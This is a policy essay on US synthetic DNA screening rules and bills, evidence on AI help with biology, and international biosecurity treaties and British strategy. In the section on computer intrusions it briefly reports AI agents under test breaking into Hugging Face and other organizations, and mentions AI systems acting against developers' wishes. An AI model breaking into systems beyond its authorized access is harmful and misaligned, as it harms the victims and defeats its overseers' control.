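Under the policy, buyers without federal research money can still use a supplier that screens nobody. This is its largest gap, and the 2024 framework had it too. The policy asks officials to apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no means of enforcing this. Attackers are also unlikely to be federal grant holders, and neither Aum Shinrikyo nor Larry Wayne Harris had an American research grant.

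The policy could still protect against such people indirectly. A supplier with many university customers may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes this will happen and make synthetic DNA harder for a skilled person acting alone to get. But a supplier with only private customers has no reason to take on the cost. According to the policy's preamble, competitors that don't screen put responsible companies at a disadvantage. NSTM-6 reduces that disadvantage only where customers have federal grants.

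The policy's effect abroad is similarly uneven. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only in the United States, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Before the policy appeared, Mehta and Hopkins argued that American purchasing requirements could spread screening to other countries because foreign companies want American customers. That should work for companies that sell to American universities, but an attacker could look for a company that does not.

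Esvelt also criticized the 50-nucleotide threshold, because someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Lowering the threshold from 200 to 50 means an attacker who wants to avoid screening needs at least four times as many pieces, which used to be a serious obstacle but may not remain one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new methods of assembling genomes from short pieces. They also think AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, may defeat many current screening procedures unless suppliers improve them.

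Monrad and colleagues are among the policy's strongest supporters. They celebrated NSTM-6 the day after its release, and they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But they admit that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would then give it a lower priority. They think the technical window may be narrowing just as the political window has produced a policy.

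Older benchtop synthesizers are another weak point. The new controls apply to newly made machines, and Gronvall worries about the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

Gronvall's broader objection is that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, so screening can only be one safeguard among several. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic. This is a good argument about priorities, but it gives little reason to oppose screening. Universities will bear part of the cost, and Esvelt expects a heavy extra workload for their biosafety officers.

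A future president could also replace NSTM-6, as Trump replaced Biden's framework. ARI warned OSTP in July 2025 that "policy whiplash" between administrations would give companies less reason to invest in screening, and it asked Congress to write the requirement into law. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, so the first is due by November 2030, almost two years into the next presidential term.

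## The screening bills in Congress and the AI companies' letter of 2026

A law could extend NSTM-6's requirements to buyers who don't receive federal research money, and no president could repeal it alone. In January 2026, two senators introduced a bill that would bind every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States. In June, the heads of the largest AI companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Congress had not done so by mid-November.

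### What the evidence on AI and biology showed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a model with stricter safeguards than it had used before. The company added filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and made the model's weights harder to steal. Its policy called for these safeguards unless it could rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training to make such a weapon. Anthropic could not rule this out, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous. In one of its tests, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

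OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It too called the step a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. Both companies accepted filters that also turn away biologists with legitimate questions. But taking a precaution shows only that a company is unsure, and outsiders could check little of the testing behind either decision.

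That April, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and several partners had published an independent test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, chosen to be hard to answer with a search engine. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists. The result was much stronger evidence than that of 2023, but the test used written questions, so it did not address the skeptics' argument about hands-on skill.

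Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested that argument in a randomized trial it published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried a series of tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Roughly half could use the leading chatbots of the time as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the chatbot group (about 5 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (about 7 percent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

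The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with a chatbot and 55 percent without, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from moderately less likely to more than twice as likely.

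The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. It also shows that a model's high score on a virology test is a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory with models of the same generation. But it cannot rule out a smaller effect, because few people finished the core tasks. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would reliably have detected a benefit only if chatbots had raised the completion rate from about 7 percent to about 22 percent. The trial also tested beginners, so it does not show how much a chatbot would help a trained biologist.

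It also provides little evidence about newer models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several tests of biological ability into an index, and scores have risen steadily from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones only because their developers trained them to refuse risky questions. But every test in the index runs on a computer, and the trial gives reason to doubt that such scores carry over to the laboratory. Repeating the trial with the models of 2026 would help most, but nobody seems to have done so. Until someone does, a legislator can reasonably believe that the danger has grown since 2025 but cannot know by how much.

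### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on January 29, 2026, shortly before Active Site published its trial. Each was the third-ranking member of their party in the Senate, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. Earlier bipartisan bills had dealt with standards and guidance, and Markey and Eshoo had introduced the main mandatory bill in 2023 with only Democratic sponsors.

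The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules. They would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who sells them benchtop synthesizers, including resellers. Foreign companies with American customers would have to comply, but American companies would not have to screen what they sell abroad. The rules would still reach a large part of the market, since Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases.

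Companies would have to check orders against Commerce's list of dangerous sequences and verify that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. They would also have to be able to report suspicious orders to a shared system for detecting people who split an order among several sellers. The system would be designed to protect customers' privacy. Commerce would audit companies and send them test orders at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status.

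The attorney general could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000, with both limits rising with inflation. These sums would hurt a small seller far more than a large one, and the bill has no exemption for small companies. It would let companies skip customer checks for clearly harmless sequences, and universities and other institutions with a good record could get a faster review.

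Some parts of the bill look unfinished. It leaves the Commerce Department to set the minimum length of the sequences that companies must check. It does not explicitly require companies to keep records of their orders, though investigators would need them after an attack. One clause on penalties refers to a paragraph that does not exist. Under the bill, anyone who receives federal funds could buy only from compliant sellers, whereas NSTM-6 limits this rule to research money.

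The sponsors called screening a "stopgap" in the bill's text. The bill would also have the White House science office spend 90 days reviewing all federal rules on biological safety and security, which several agencies share, and draw up a plan to simplify them. It would create a "sandbox" at NIST where companies and researchers could test new safeguards. Both provisions would have made the bill easier for Republicans to support, because Cotton could present it as repairing outdated regulation as well as adding new rules.

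### The two House bills

The House has a later bill with a similar aim and an older one that requires much less of companies. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) records that members introduced the later bill on August 31, 2026, with support from both parties, "to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce". The reference to foreign commerce suggests that the bill would cover more than sales to American customers, and NTI wants a final law to cover sales abroad.

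NTI sees strengths in both S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and wants their sponsors to merge them. In the merged version, Commerce would write the rules, as in S. 3741, and NIST would test the screening systems, including on sequences that AI has redesigned. Since NSTM-6 already gives NIST much of the testing, the main question for Congress is who should regulate companies whose customers have no federal grants.

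H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, got further than either. It would have NIST develop voluntary technical standards for screening. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* announced that the House had passed it, and BillTrack50 shows that the Senate received it on July 21, 2026. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows that the bill's supporters used a procedure for bills with little opposition, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

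| Bill | Introduced | Main provision | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3029 | April 29, 2025 | Voluntary screening standards, with $5 million a year authorized for NIST | Passed the House in July and went to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| S. 3741 | January 29, 2026 | Binding rules from the Commerce Department for sellers to American customers | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee |
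| H.R. 10197 | August 31, 2026 | Measures to make DNA and RNA synthesis more secure in domestic and foreign trade | Went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, recommends the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". The lack of regulation probably explains the bill's progress better than sponsorship does, since all three bills had bipartisan support. The bill would still be useful, because NSTM-6 makes NIST's duties depend on funding and H.R. 3029 would authorize, but not appropriate, $25 million over five years. But advocates would be wrong to count it as a success for mandatory screening, because it reflects agreement on standards, not on who must follow them.

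### The biotechnology commission

Many of the ideas in S. 3741 had appeared earlier in the work of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created in the fiscal 2022 defense bill. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) proposed minimum standards for every synthetic DNA seller that is based in the United States or ships there. It also proposed joint exercises in which the government, sellers and customers would test whether the standards worked.

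The commission's main concern was that China might overtake the United States in biotechnology. In its final report in April 2025, it asked for at least $15 billion over five years, mostly to help the American industry grow. It had played down the risk from chatbots in 2024, so its support for screening did not depend on the warnings about AI. This made it a useful ally for screening advocates, because it could recommend screening to members of Congress who cared about competition with China but had little interest in AI safety.

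The commission also had an advantage that advisory panels usually lack, because some of its members, including its chair, Senator Todd Young, sat in Congress and could introduce its recommendations themselves. By August 2026, NSCEB (2026) counted 32 bipartisan bills containing its recommendations. The commission was effective at getting ideas onto the agenda, but this also meant that screening had to compete with many other bills, even among its supporters. In late September, commission members announced two more bills, on protecting biological data and infrastructure, as the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported.

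The commission's legal authority expires on December 31, 2026, a few days before the congressional session ends. NSCEB wrote in its September newsletter that it would soon "disappear into the sunset". Its members in Congress will stay there if they are reelected, but the staff who drafted and tracked the bills will need new jobs.

### Reedley

In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, a farming town in California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found people working in an unlicensed laboratory, with nearly 1,000 mice and many containers of biological material. Some were labeled as dangerous pathogens, including HIV and the malaria parasite. The business sold medical tests, and prosecutors later charged its owner, a Chinese citizen named Jia Bei Zhu, with selling Covid-19 tests without approval and lying to officials.

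A House committee on China reported in November 2023 that the CDC had been slow to respond to local officials and had refused to test the samples. Nobody established what many of the containers held. The committee found no proof that anyone at the laboratory had tried to make a weapon. The case still embarrassed the government, because a private laboratory with no federal grants had gone unnoticed until someone saw a hose. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

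Early in 2026, federal agents found what they suspected was another illegal laboratory, in a Las Vegas-area house that investigators connected to Zhu. Mehta and Hopkins write that the discovery led to calls for tighter measures, especially for Chinese suppliers of DNA. Some members of Congress already distrusted those suppliers. Idaho Business Review notes that in 2025 the House committee on China had written to the heads of the FBI and national intelligence about GenScript, a large DNA seller with operations in China.

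Reedley was a better argument for inspecting private laboratories than for screening DNA orders. There is no sign that the laboratory's owner had ordered synthetic DNA to make a pathogen, so S. 3741's screening rules would probably have made no difference. The bill's review of gaps between agencies does fit the case. Still, Reedley helped the case for screening in roughly the way Larry Wayne Harris's plague order had helped the case for the transfer rules of 1996, by giving politicians a real person and a real building to talk about and making the gap in oversight easy to explain. The suspect was also Chinese, which drew the attention of Republicans who might otherwise have seen the bill as more regulation.

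Advocates produced a more relevant demonstration by testing sellers themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in a summary of S. 3741 that several American companies had shipped pieces of select-agent viruses to home addresses without asking questions. The shipments were evidence of the failure the bill would address, although a fragment is far short of a complete virus.

### Why AI companies asked for rules on DNA sellers

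The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter published on June 3, 2026. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN, reprints the letter and names two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, as the main organizers. Other signatories included biologists, former White House officials and critics of the AI industry. NSCEB counted 69 signatories in the week the letter came out.

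The letter's signatories asked Congress to require screening of DNA orders and of the machines that make DNA before the session ended. They also wanted sellers to keep records of every order, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer even if it had passed the initial screening. S. 3741 does not explicitly require such records. In the meantime, the signatories suggested, states could adopt requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. California did so that September.

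The letter made more careful claims about AI than much of the testimony and publicity of 2023. Its signatories cited the finding that AI systems outperform virologists on technical questions, but called the evidence about present dangers "genuinely mixed". They argued that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI, since scientists had recognized the weakness decades earlier. This argument made the letter easier to sign for people who disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy, and harder to discredit with a negative experiment such as Active Site's.

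AI companies had several reasons to want the law. They cannot make a chatbot useful to medical researchers while refusing every question that could help an attacker, so they benefit from a check at a later stage. One company's filters also cannot stop people from using a rival's model or one they have downloaded. Screening would cost AI companies nothing, while an attack involving a chatbot could bring them lawsuits and much harsher regulation. It is reasonable to suspect they preferred a law that regulated another industry.

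The DNA companies that supported mandatory screening still wanted a law that would bind their cheaper rivals. Gammack, who heads one of them, supports S. 3741 and also wants better technology to catch sequences that AI has redesigned. The companies also wanted to avoid different rules in every state. The letter expressed hope that states would copy the same federal and industry standards, but a company selling across the country would prefer one law.

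### Objections to the bills

The companies' enthusiasm for the bills can be used as an argument against them, because it raises the concern of what economists call "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to control, often by keeping out new competitors. Mehta and Hopkins see this risk for small DNA sellers. They would reduce it by encouraging independent companies to sell screening as a service, based on public NIST standards, so that small sellers need not build their own systems. But they warn that requiring sellers to use such services too early could shrink the market, and that a mandate without reliable tests could become a paperwork exercise.

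Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that a single standard would prevent capture. Two of them work for Americans for Responsible Innovation and the third for the American Enterprise Institute, so they were already committed to the policy. Their argument is reasonable for software, because free screening tools exist. It is weaker for staff, because a small company would still need someone who can decide whether an unknown customer has a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. S. 3741 offers companies government help with ambiguous orders, which might do more for small sellers than free software would.

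Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a similar result in the United States. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, and nobody has good estimates of either. The costs are more certain. Most large sellers already screen, so a law would mainly add costs for those that don't and delays for their customers.

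A harder objection is that the bills regulate the wrong industry. On this view, if AI creates a new danger, the companies that build AI should be the ones regulated, and a law on DNA orders gives politicians an excuse not to regulate them.

The two approaches cover different failures. Rules for AI companies can limit what a chatbot will explain, but they do little about a model that someone has already downloaded or a trained biologist who needs no chatbot. Screening works in both cases if the attacker has to order DNA. SecureBio, whose staff have long worked on screening, therefore also wants rules for AI models. It proposes independent tests of biological ability for any model the government buys or uses, legal protection for developers who submit their models to testing and fix what the testers find, and a national standard that keeps advanced biological capabilities away from unverified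 users.

The objection would be stronger if AI companies had offered screening instead of rules for themselves. Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory model testing in 2023, and OpenAI called for binding federal safety rules in September 2026. The rules they wanted are open to criticism, but the letter did not commit anyone to leaving AI models unregulated.

### Did the computer intrusions help biology?

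In the summer of 2026 Congress and the White House faced a different AI problem. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. These break-ins came closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than any biological warning had, because they were sudden and had identifiable victims.

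Computer security had already taken over the discussion that spring. According to SecureBio, the most urgent AI issue in Washington became Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in important software. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected companies and agencies. Two months later, it released a related model, Fable, to the public. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide until the department relented.

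SecureBio fears that officials will improvise in the same way when a model becomes dangerous in biology, which it calls a "Bio Mythos" moment. It expects that moment to be harder to recognize. A model can demonstrate that it can break into a computer by doing so, but a biological capability causes harm only after someone has done the laboratory work, so there may be no single event that settles whether a model is dangerous. The worry is plausible, and it makes the computer intrusions an imperfect lesson for biology, because they showed how governments react to visible harm but not how they would notice a danger that is hard to see.

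OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), used the alarm to push for legislation. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He used "window" in both of the senses relevant here. He wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now", meaning that politicians were ready to act, and warned of a closing window in which to set up safeguards before AI outgrew the institutions meant to govern it.

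Biology was a small part of Lehane's statement, which mostly dealt with AI systems that help build their successors or act against their developers' wishes, and with how companies should monitor and report such behavior. He mentioned synthetic DNA when endorsing AB 1864, one of four California bills OpenAI backed that day. The legislature had already passed the bill, so OpenAI's support could only have influenced Governor Newsom, who signed it three weeks later. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four bills, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

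The White House's main response had even less to do with biology. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees on safety, the Associated Press reported. Auditors could examine how well an AI company guards against biological misuse, but no DNA company signed the accord, and it could not make anyone screen DNA orders.

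The order of events suggests that the intrusions did not create the support for screening. Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill in January, California's bill followed in February, and the AI companies signed their letter in June. The House passed H.R. 3029 within days of the first news about Hugging Face, but the bill had been in Congress for more than a year. The summer's events probably sped up measures that were close to completion. In ChinaTalk's view, AI incidents had revived the administration's interest in biosecurity, and NSTM-6 and Newsom's signature on AB 1864 came within four months of the July attack. A bill to make screening mandatory was also introduced in the House on August 31, though its sponsors may have been planning it for months.

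Screening seems more likely to have been crowded out in Congress. Lehane mentioned several serious proposals on advanced AI that members were drafting that autumn, and some of the same committees would have had to consider both those and the screening bills before the session ended. Biology was still on the agenda, since a House Science subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity for September 16, according to Legis1. But the summer's events gave members a reason to work first on rules for AI companies, which would be harder to write than screening rules and would meet more opposition. On balance, the intrusions probably helped screening measures that an official could adopt alone, but did little for those that needed a majority in Congress.

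### After the November elections

Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law by November 12, 2026, nine days after the congressional elections. Both will expire if Congress does not pass them before the session ends in early January. NTI was already asking for a merged bill early in the next Congress, the 120th, which suggests that it did not expect one before then.

The usual way to pass a bill so late is to attach it to the annual defense bill. Supporters of other biotechnology measures did this a year earlier with the BIOSECURE Act, which keeps federal agencies from doing business with certain foreign biotechnology companies and with companies that use their products. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026) explains that the act entered the Senate's defense bill as an amendment in the summer of 2025 and became law that December. In 2026 members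 of Congress submitted several of the commission's bills as amendments, apparently to the House defense bill. NSCEB's list of these includes a national biotechnology office and a project to sequence the genomes of plants and animals on public land. Such measures mostly create programs, whereas a mandate on private companies is harder to add quietly, especially when the House and Senate have different versions of it.

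NSTM-6 may make the next screening bill easier or harder to pass. It gives Congress a detailed system to copy, and a company that has already qualified to supply universities would lose little if the same rules covered its competitors. But it also gives members of Congress a stronger basis than the 2010 guidance or Biden's order did for saying that the government is already dealing with screening.

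The sponsors would also have to rewrite parts of S. 3741 to fit the new policy. As written, the bill would replace earlier federal screening guidelines only if they are voluntary, so NSTM-6's conditions on grants would probably stay in force beside it. A company could then need one approval from Commerce and another to sell to universities. Commerce would have a year to write its rules, so even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the rules might not be ready until after NSTM-6 takes full effect that October.

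## Treaties, and the rules of Britain and the European Union

The screening bills in Congress need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. A treaty is harder to agree on, because it binds only the governments that accept it, and the talks usually run by consensus, so one large country can stop them. Since the 1990s, governments have made two large attempts to agree on binding international rules on biological risk. Both sets of talks had timetables that ran past the events that prompted them, and the United States left both before they ended.

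### The inspection protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Iraq had also signed the treaty, and its own program came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Members asked a group of experts to assess ways to check compliance. The group considered 21 measures and found that none would be enough alone, but some combinations could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in January 1995.

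By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a 210-page compromise text. Each country would declare its biodefense programs, its highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new international organization would visit some of these sites at random and investigate if one government accused another of cheating.

On July 25, 2001, the American delegation rejected the protocol's text and said that no redrafting could save it. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefense laboratories. The first objection was serious. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and the UN inspectors in Iraq, who had much wider powers than the protocol offered, needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had a biological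 weapons program. But supporters wanted the protocol to make cheating riskier and to give honest governments a way to answer accusations, and they did not expect it to catch every cheat.

The second objection looked weaker by September, when the New York Times reported that the United States was running secret biodefense projects. In one, the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Other countries could reasonably wonder whether such work was purely defensive, and the protocol's declarations might have helped settle the question.

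### Why the anthrax letters changed nothing

The first anthrax letters went out on September 18, less than eight weeks after the American rejection. Biological weapons now had the world's attention and a finished proposal was available, but the United States held to its position at a conference to review the convention in November. On the last day, December 7, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The other delegations were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year.

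The protocol would have checked on governments, so it was poorly suited to preventing attacks like the anthrax letters. Investigators soon found that the spores belonged to a strain common in American laboratories, and occasional visits by foreign inspectors would hardly have stopped one person from taking some. The Bush administration could therefore treat the letters as a reason to strengthen criminal law and laboratory security at home. The Clinton administration had left proposals for both, and Bush urged other countries to pass criminal laws of their own.

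The officials who had rejected the text in July were also still in office, and the text had not changed. In December the administration announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia, so its distrust of arms control went well beyond biology. If the letters had arrived in June, rejecting the text would have embarrassed the administration more, but its objections would have been the same.

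The remaining countries could have adopted a protocol by themselves, but few saw the point of inspections that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, and China and Iran also had reservations. In 2002 members settled for yearly meetings to exchange views.

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in December 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group is due to send recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegations had made progress on a body to advise on new science. They remained divided over trade, because some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, and others want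 to keep the right to refuse exports that could help a weapons program. The British government's yearly policy review, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), gives a somewhat more optimistic account and reports provisional agreement on most of the proposals.

### Trump's verification proposal and the talks with China

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He linked the idea to the suspicion that reckless experiments abroad had caused Covid-19.

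The speech did not explain what the system would examine. Software could plausibly compare satellite images, scientific papers and trade records to identify a laboratory whose purchases do not fit its declared work. This would avoid the American objection of 2001, since reading public data does not give foreigners access to anyone's laboratory. But someone would still have to visit the suspected laboratory, and the convention has no inspectors. The government concerned could also dismiss the finding as American propaganda, especially if Americans had trained the system. NTI's account of the August 2026 session does not mention the idea.

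Proving that someone has used a biological weapon is easier than finding a hidden program, and a few governments can do it without a new treaty. Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands analyzed samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine. They took the finding to the bodies that oversee the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The UK government also describes a new working group on biological weapons within the G7, whose members are wealthy democracies and where neither Russia nor China can block a decision.

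The 2026 talks between the United States and China seem to have included little about biology. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, notes that remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after the summit of May 14–15 pointed to possible official cooperation on biosecurity and AI safety. Until then, most discussion of the subject had taken place in unofficial meetings between experts. Remarks by one official are about the weakest sign of a policy window, much weaker than a deadline or a named negotiator.

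Goldsmith (2026), in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that AI models anyone can download endanger both the United States and China, and that neither country can control them alone. He recommends common standards for screening the private development of dangerous agents, and would invite China to help write them. The two countries do share an interest here, since many of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. He also wants the United States to build up its intelligence work on biological threats and share some of the results with Beijing, but such sharing is hard to imagine while Congress is passing laws to keep Chinese biotechnology companies out of federal contracts.

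### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The second attempt at binding rules began during Covid-19. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics and set a deadline of May 2024, which they missed. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favor, none voted against and 11 abstained.

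The United States did not take part. On his first day back in office, Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026, and had told American officials to stop negotiating. The other countries went on without the United States, which the members of the weapons convention had chosen not to do in 2001. One likely reason for the difference is that a pandemic agreement is still useful without the United States, because other countries can share viruses and vaccines among themselves. An inspection system that exempts the strongest military power is much less attractive. Goldsmith fears, though, that without American money and leadership WHO will be badly prepared to detect new outbreaks or press governments for information.

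Negotiators had also made the agreement easier to adopt by postponing the hardest part, an annex on what countries get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens. Countries were already arguing about this in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies abroad were turning such samples into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the 2025 agreement, manufacturers that join the new system would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify who signs what, and when.

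Countries can't sign or ratify the treaty the Assembly adopted in 2025 until its annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains, so the treaty has no legal force yet. The annex was due in May 2026, but the talks ran out of time and negotiators asked for another year, with the option of finishing early at a special session.

The main dispute in July was about contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries wanted scientists and companies to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer countries replied that nobody could then make a company share a vaccine it had developed from their data. They are right, because it is difficult to enforce a contract against an unknown person. Richer countries can point to Covid-19, when Chinese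 scientists posted the virus's genome openly in January 2020 and vaccine developers had a design within days. Registration could be quick, but researchers would have to trust that it always would be.

In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft covers any pathogen that could spread steadily between people and cause a pandemic emergency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a network that campaigns for developing countries, reports that the open questions included whether to add a list of examples and whether to exclude influenza, which has had its own sharing system since 2011. Several delegations told Ramakrishnan there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another session in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement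 PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the goal for finalizing the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The annex was delayed even though 2026 was a bad year for outbreaks. In April a cruise ship in the South Atlantic had an outbreak of hantavirus, and Britain had to parachute military medics onto the island of Tristan da Cunha. On May 17 WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency. The annex was due that month, but the emergency did not noticeably speed up the talks. Negotiators had to agree on how much vaccine a company should give away, and more fear of Ebola does not help them decide that.

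### Britain's strategy and its yearly reports

Britain's Conservative government published the *UK Biological Security Strategy* in June 2023, aiming to make the country resilient to the whole range of biological threats by 2030. The strategy promised a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament. A senior official would oversee the work until 2030, with a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (HSToday's *UK to launch biothreats radar*).

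Advocates had asked for much of this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, welcomed the minister, the responsible official and an outside board to audit the work, which it had recommended in a 2021 report. These measures make it harder for the government to drop biological risk, because somebody has to account for it, but they don't directly create safeguards.

The Tony Blair Institute called the strategy world-leading but said its first year of implementation was slower than anticipated, and the first progress report came only after two years. King's College London argued in *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* that the test was whether the government would match its ambition with investment. The second progress report, in July 2026, lists investments of £1.83 billion in a network of national biosecurity centers and about £1 billion in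 pandemic preparedness. Fourteen departments and agencies now use a shared system for tracking biological threats, and the government has held the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

These are the government's claims about its own work, but the format shows some shortfalls. For example, a plan to extend rapid genetic testing for lung infections from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30 had reached 18 sites. In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni (2026), an American critic of biodefense policy, considers the British strategy better than the American ones of 2018 and 2022. He complains that the US government is "remarkably bad" at reporting what became of its plans.

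Progress on DNA screening has been less impressive. Britain's guidance for buyers and sellers, issued in October 2024, is voluntary, as American guidance was from 2010. In 2025 the government committed to implementing the guidance. A year later it reported that it had surveyed companies and laboratories about how far they used the guidance, and that it would decide within twelve months whether to make it law. The government also promised to look at options for legislation on the risks of AI in biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

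That phrase is standard in British politics and commits nobody to a date. A British government with a majority can usually pass any bill it gives time to, but parliamentary time is limited, and a biosecurity bill competes for it with ministers' other priorities. The Labour government that published the 2026 report has since left office, and its successor will have to decide on screening. Unlike Biden's AI order, the strategy has already survived one change of party, when Labour took over in 2024. But continuing a predecessor's strategy is much easier than finding time for a new law.

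### Screening inside the EU Biotech Act

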